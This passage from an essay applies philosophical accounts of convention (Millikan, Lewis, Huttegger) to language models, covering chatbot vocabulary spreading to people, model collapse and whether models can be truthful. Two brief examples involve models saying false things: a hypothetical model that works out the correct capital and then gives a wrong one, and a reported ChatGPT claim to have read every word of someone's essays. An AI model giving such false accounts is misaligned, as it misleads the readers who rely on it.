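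This is the clearest case in which a word's conventional content might not explain why a model produced it. The same doesn't apply to a final answer that people read and rate, because a model that used "vantage" to mean "viewpoint's shadow" or some other private notion would confuse its raters and score badly.

### From models back to people

The overused words have also spread in people's writing. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. They compared each word's frequency in 2024 with the frequency predicted from the years before ChatGPT had any influence. "Delves" was 28 times as common as predicted.

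The pandemic had also recently changed the vocabulary of medicine, but it mostly added nouns for new subjects, while the words that rose in 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper about anything. Kobak and colleagues measured how many more abstracts contained such words than predicted, and estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024. The true share could be much higher, since a model can revise an abstract without adding any of these words.

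Speech is better evidence of whether people have picked up a chatbot's vocabulary than abstracts that a chatbot has rewritten. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, studied transcripts of several hundred thousand academic talks on YouTube and even more podcast episodes. After ChatGPT's release, speakers abruptly began to use more of the words it favours, including "delve", "swift" and "meticulous".

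Some of those speakers may have been reading from scripts that a chatbot helped write. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) tried to avoid this problem by using about 22 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. Words associated with language models became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms, counted as a control, showed no significant change. The researchers caution that the increase may still be part of an ordinary trend. Comparing dates also cannot establish where a given speaker got a word.

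If a speaker did get "delve" from a chatbot, directly or through other people, her word meets Millikan's conditions for a copy, because she would now be saying "burrow into" if the chatbot had favoured that instead. Her "delve" then belongs to a lineage that ran from people to a model and back to people. The verb has lasted through greater changes than this one, since it once meant digging with a spade.

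A single chatbot can give a word unusual weight of precedent, because it can use the word in millions of conversations and keeps using it whatever its users say. This makes it a little like the confederates who stuck to one name in the naming game. The comparison is limited, because players in that game lost money when they failed to match, while nobody loses anything by saying "look into" to someone who says "delve".

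So far, people seem to have adopted words that language models use especially often without changing what the words mean. The studies measure how often speakers use a word, and they don't show that anyone has begun to use "meticulous" for something other than careful work. They are evidence that models can influence which of several conventional forms people choose, but not that models can change what those forms mean.

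### Model text in the training text

Text that models write can also become training data for later models. Future collections of training text will include some of the abstracts that Kobak and colleagues studied, along with many other pages that a chatbot wrote or revised. Nobody knows the total share, because programs for detecting model text are unreliable. Some developers also add such text on purpose. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) states that synthetic text, generated by other models, made up 40 per cent of Phi-4's training mixture.

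If models learned only from other models, rare words would gradually disappear. Suppose that a word makes up one in every million words of a model's output, and that the next model trains on a million words of that output. The chance that the word doesn't appear at all is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

A model can't pass on a word that never appeared in its training data, so each further generation can only lose more words. Real training collections are far larger than a million words, but the same reasoning applies to far rarer words and names.

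Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model further on text from the model before it, and repeated this several times. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in each round, the models got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models didn't collapse if each generation's text was added to the earlier human text instead of replacing it.

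These chains resemble the ones in which people passed on a made-up alien language. There too, the language lost distinctions when people copied it without having to communicate with anyone, and kept them when a filter stood in for communication. Most model text on the internet has passed through a similar filter, since somebody usually asked for it, read it and decided it was worth publishing. The filter is weaker when people publish text without reading it.

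A name that one model takes from another model's text can keep its content, just as "Peano" kept its content on its way to Luke. The danger is that models may repeat each other's mistakes about Peano, which would make what they write less true even though it would still be about him.

### Whether readers help to keep the conventions going

When Ezra Klein used GPT-5's answer to find a camp, he responded to its words in the usual way and benefited. On Millikan's account, a success like this gives a hearer a reason to keep responding to such words as before. This reason is the same whether a person or a model produced the words.

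The speaker's part is harder to find. Ben's response gave Ann a reason to do the same again, but a chatbot's weights don't change when a reader finds its answer useful. They change only if developers train on ratings or conversations, or if the reader publishes the text and it ends up in later training data. Either route can now make models produce a form more often because readers responded well to it. But the effect comes months later, often in a different model, and only if developers choose to use the data.

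Readers of model text help to sustain conventions that English speakers already sustain among themselves. People would go on calling dogs "dogs" if every language model were switched off tomorrow. But if people stopped speaking and writing English, nobody's responses would keep the models' words tied to dogs, and the models would just be repeating an old language to each other. This could change for technical terms that people mostly see in chatbots' answers.

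Lewis would have asked instead whether a model can be a party to the convention of truthfulness and trust. A model trained only to continue text isn't truthful in his sense. Williams imagines one continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography. It might work out the correct capital as an intermediate step, then give a wrong one because that is the more probable continuation. The model has done its task well without trying to avoid saying something false.

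Feedback training for accuracy brings a model closer to truthfulness, even if raters' beliefs set the standard. There are many exceptions, such as ChatGPT's claim to have read every word of Guinzburg's essays, but Lewis's conditions allow for some among people too. His other conditions are harder to meet, because they require the parties to a convention to believe that others conform to it, to conform for that reason, and to prefer that everyone conform. If interpretationism is correct, a model might have such beliefs and preferences, but we would need to show that attributing them explains its behaviour well. A model's belief in what a user says about Professor Lu doesn't by itself show that it prefers people in general to be truthful in English.

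Under Huttegger's definition, a pattern is a convention if anyone who deviates from it alone does worse and a different pattern could have worked. A model's word use during feedback training meets this definition if we count reward as the model's payoff. A model that swapped "hot" and "cold" while its raters didn't would get low scores, but so would a model that failed to swap them when all its raters had. However, the model gets this payoff only during training. Afterward, it loses nothing by misusing a word, whereas a person who misuses one may not get what they asked for.

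Passengers trust the automatic announcements at a railway station, and have good reason to, although the loudspeaker has no beliefs about trains. The convention is between the passengers and the staff who keep the announcements accurate. A chatbot's developers have a similar responsibility, but they don't write its sentences or check them one by one, so their own truthfulness gives readers less reason to trust what it says. Readers have to rely more on how often the chatbot has been right about similar things. If it is wrong too often, they will stop believing it, as the shop's regular customers stopped believing the sign about the last day of the sale, but they will still understand what it says.
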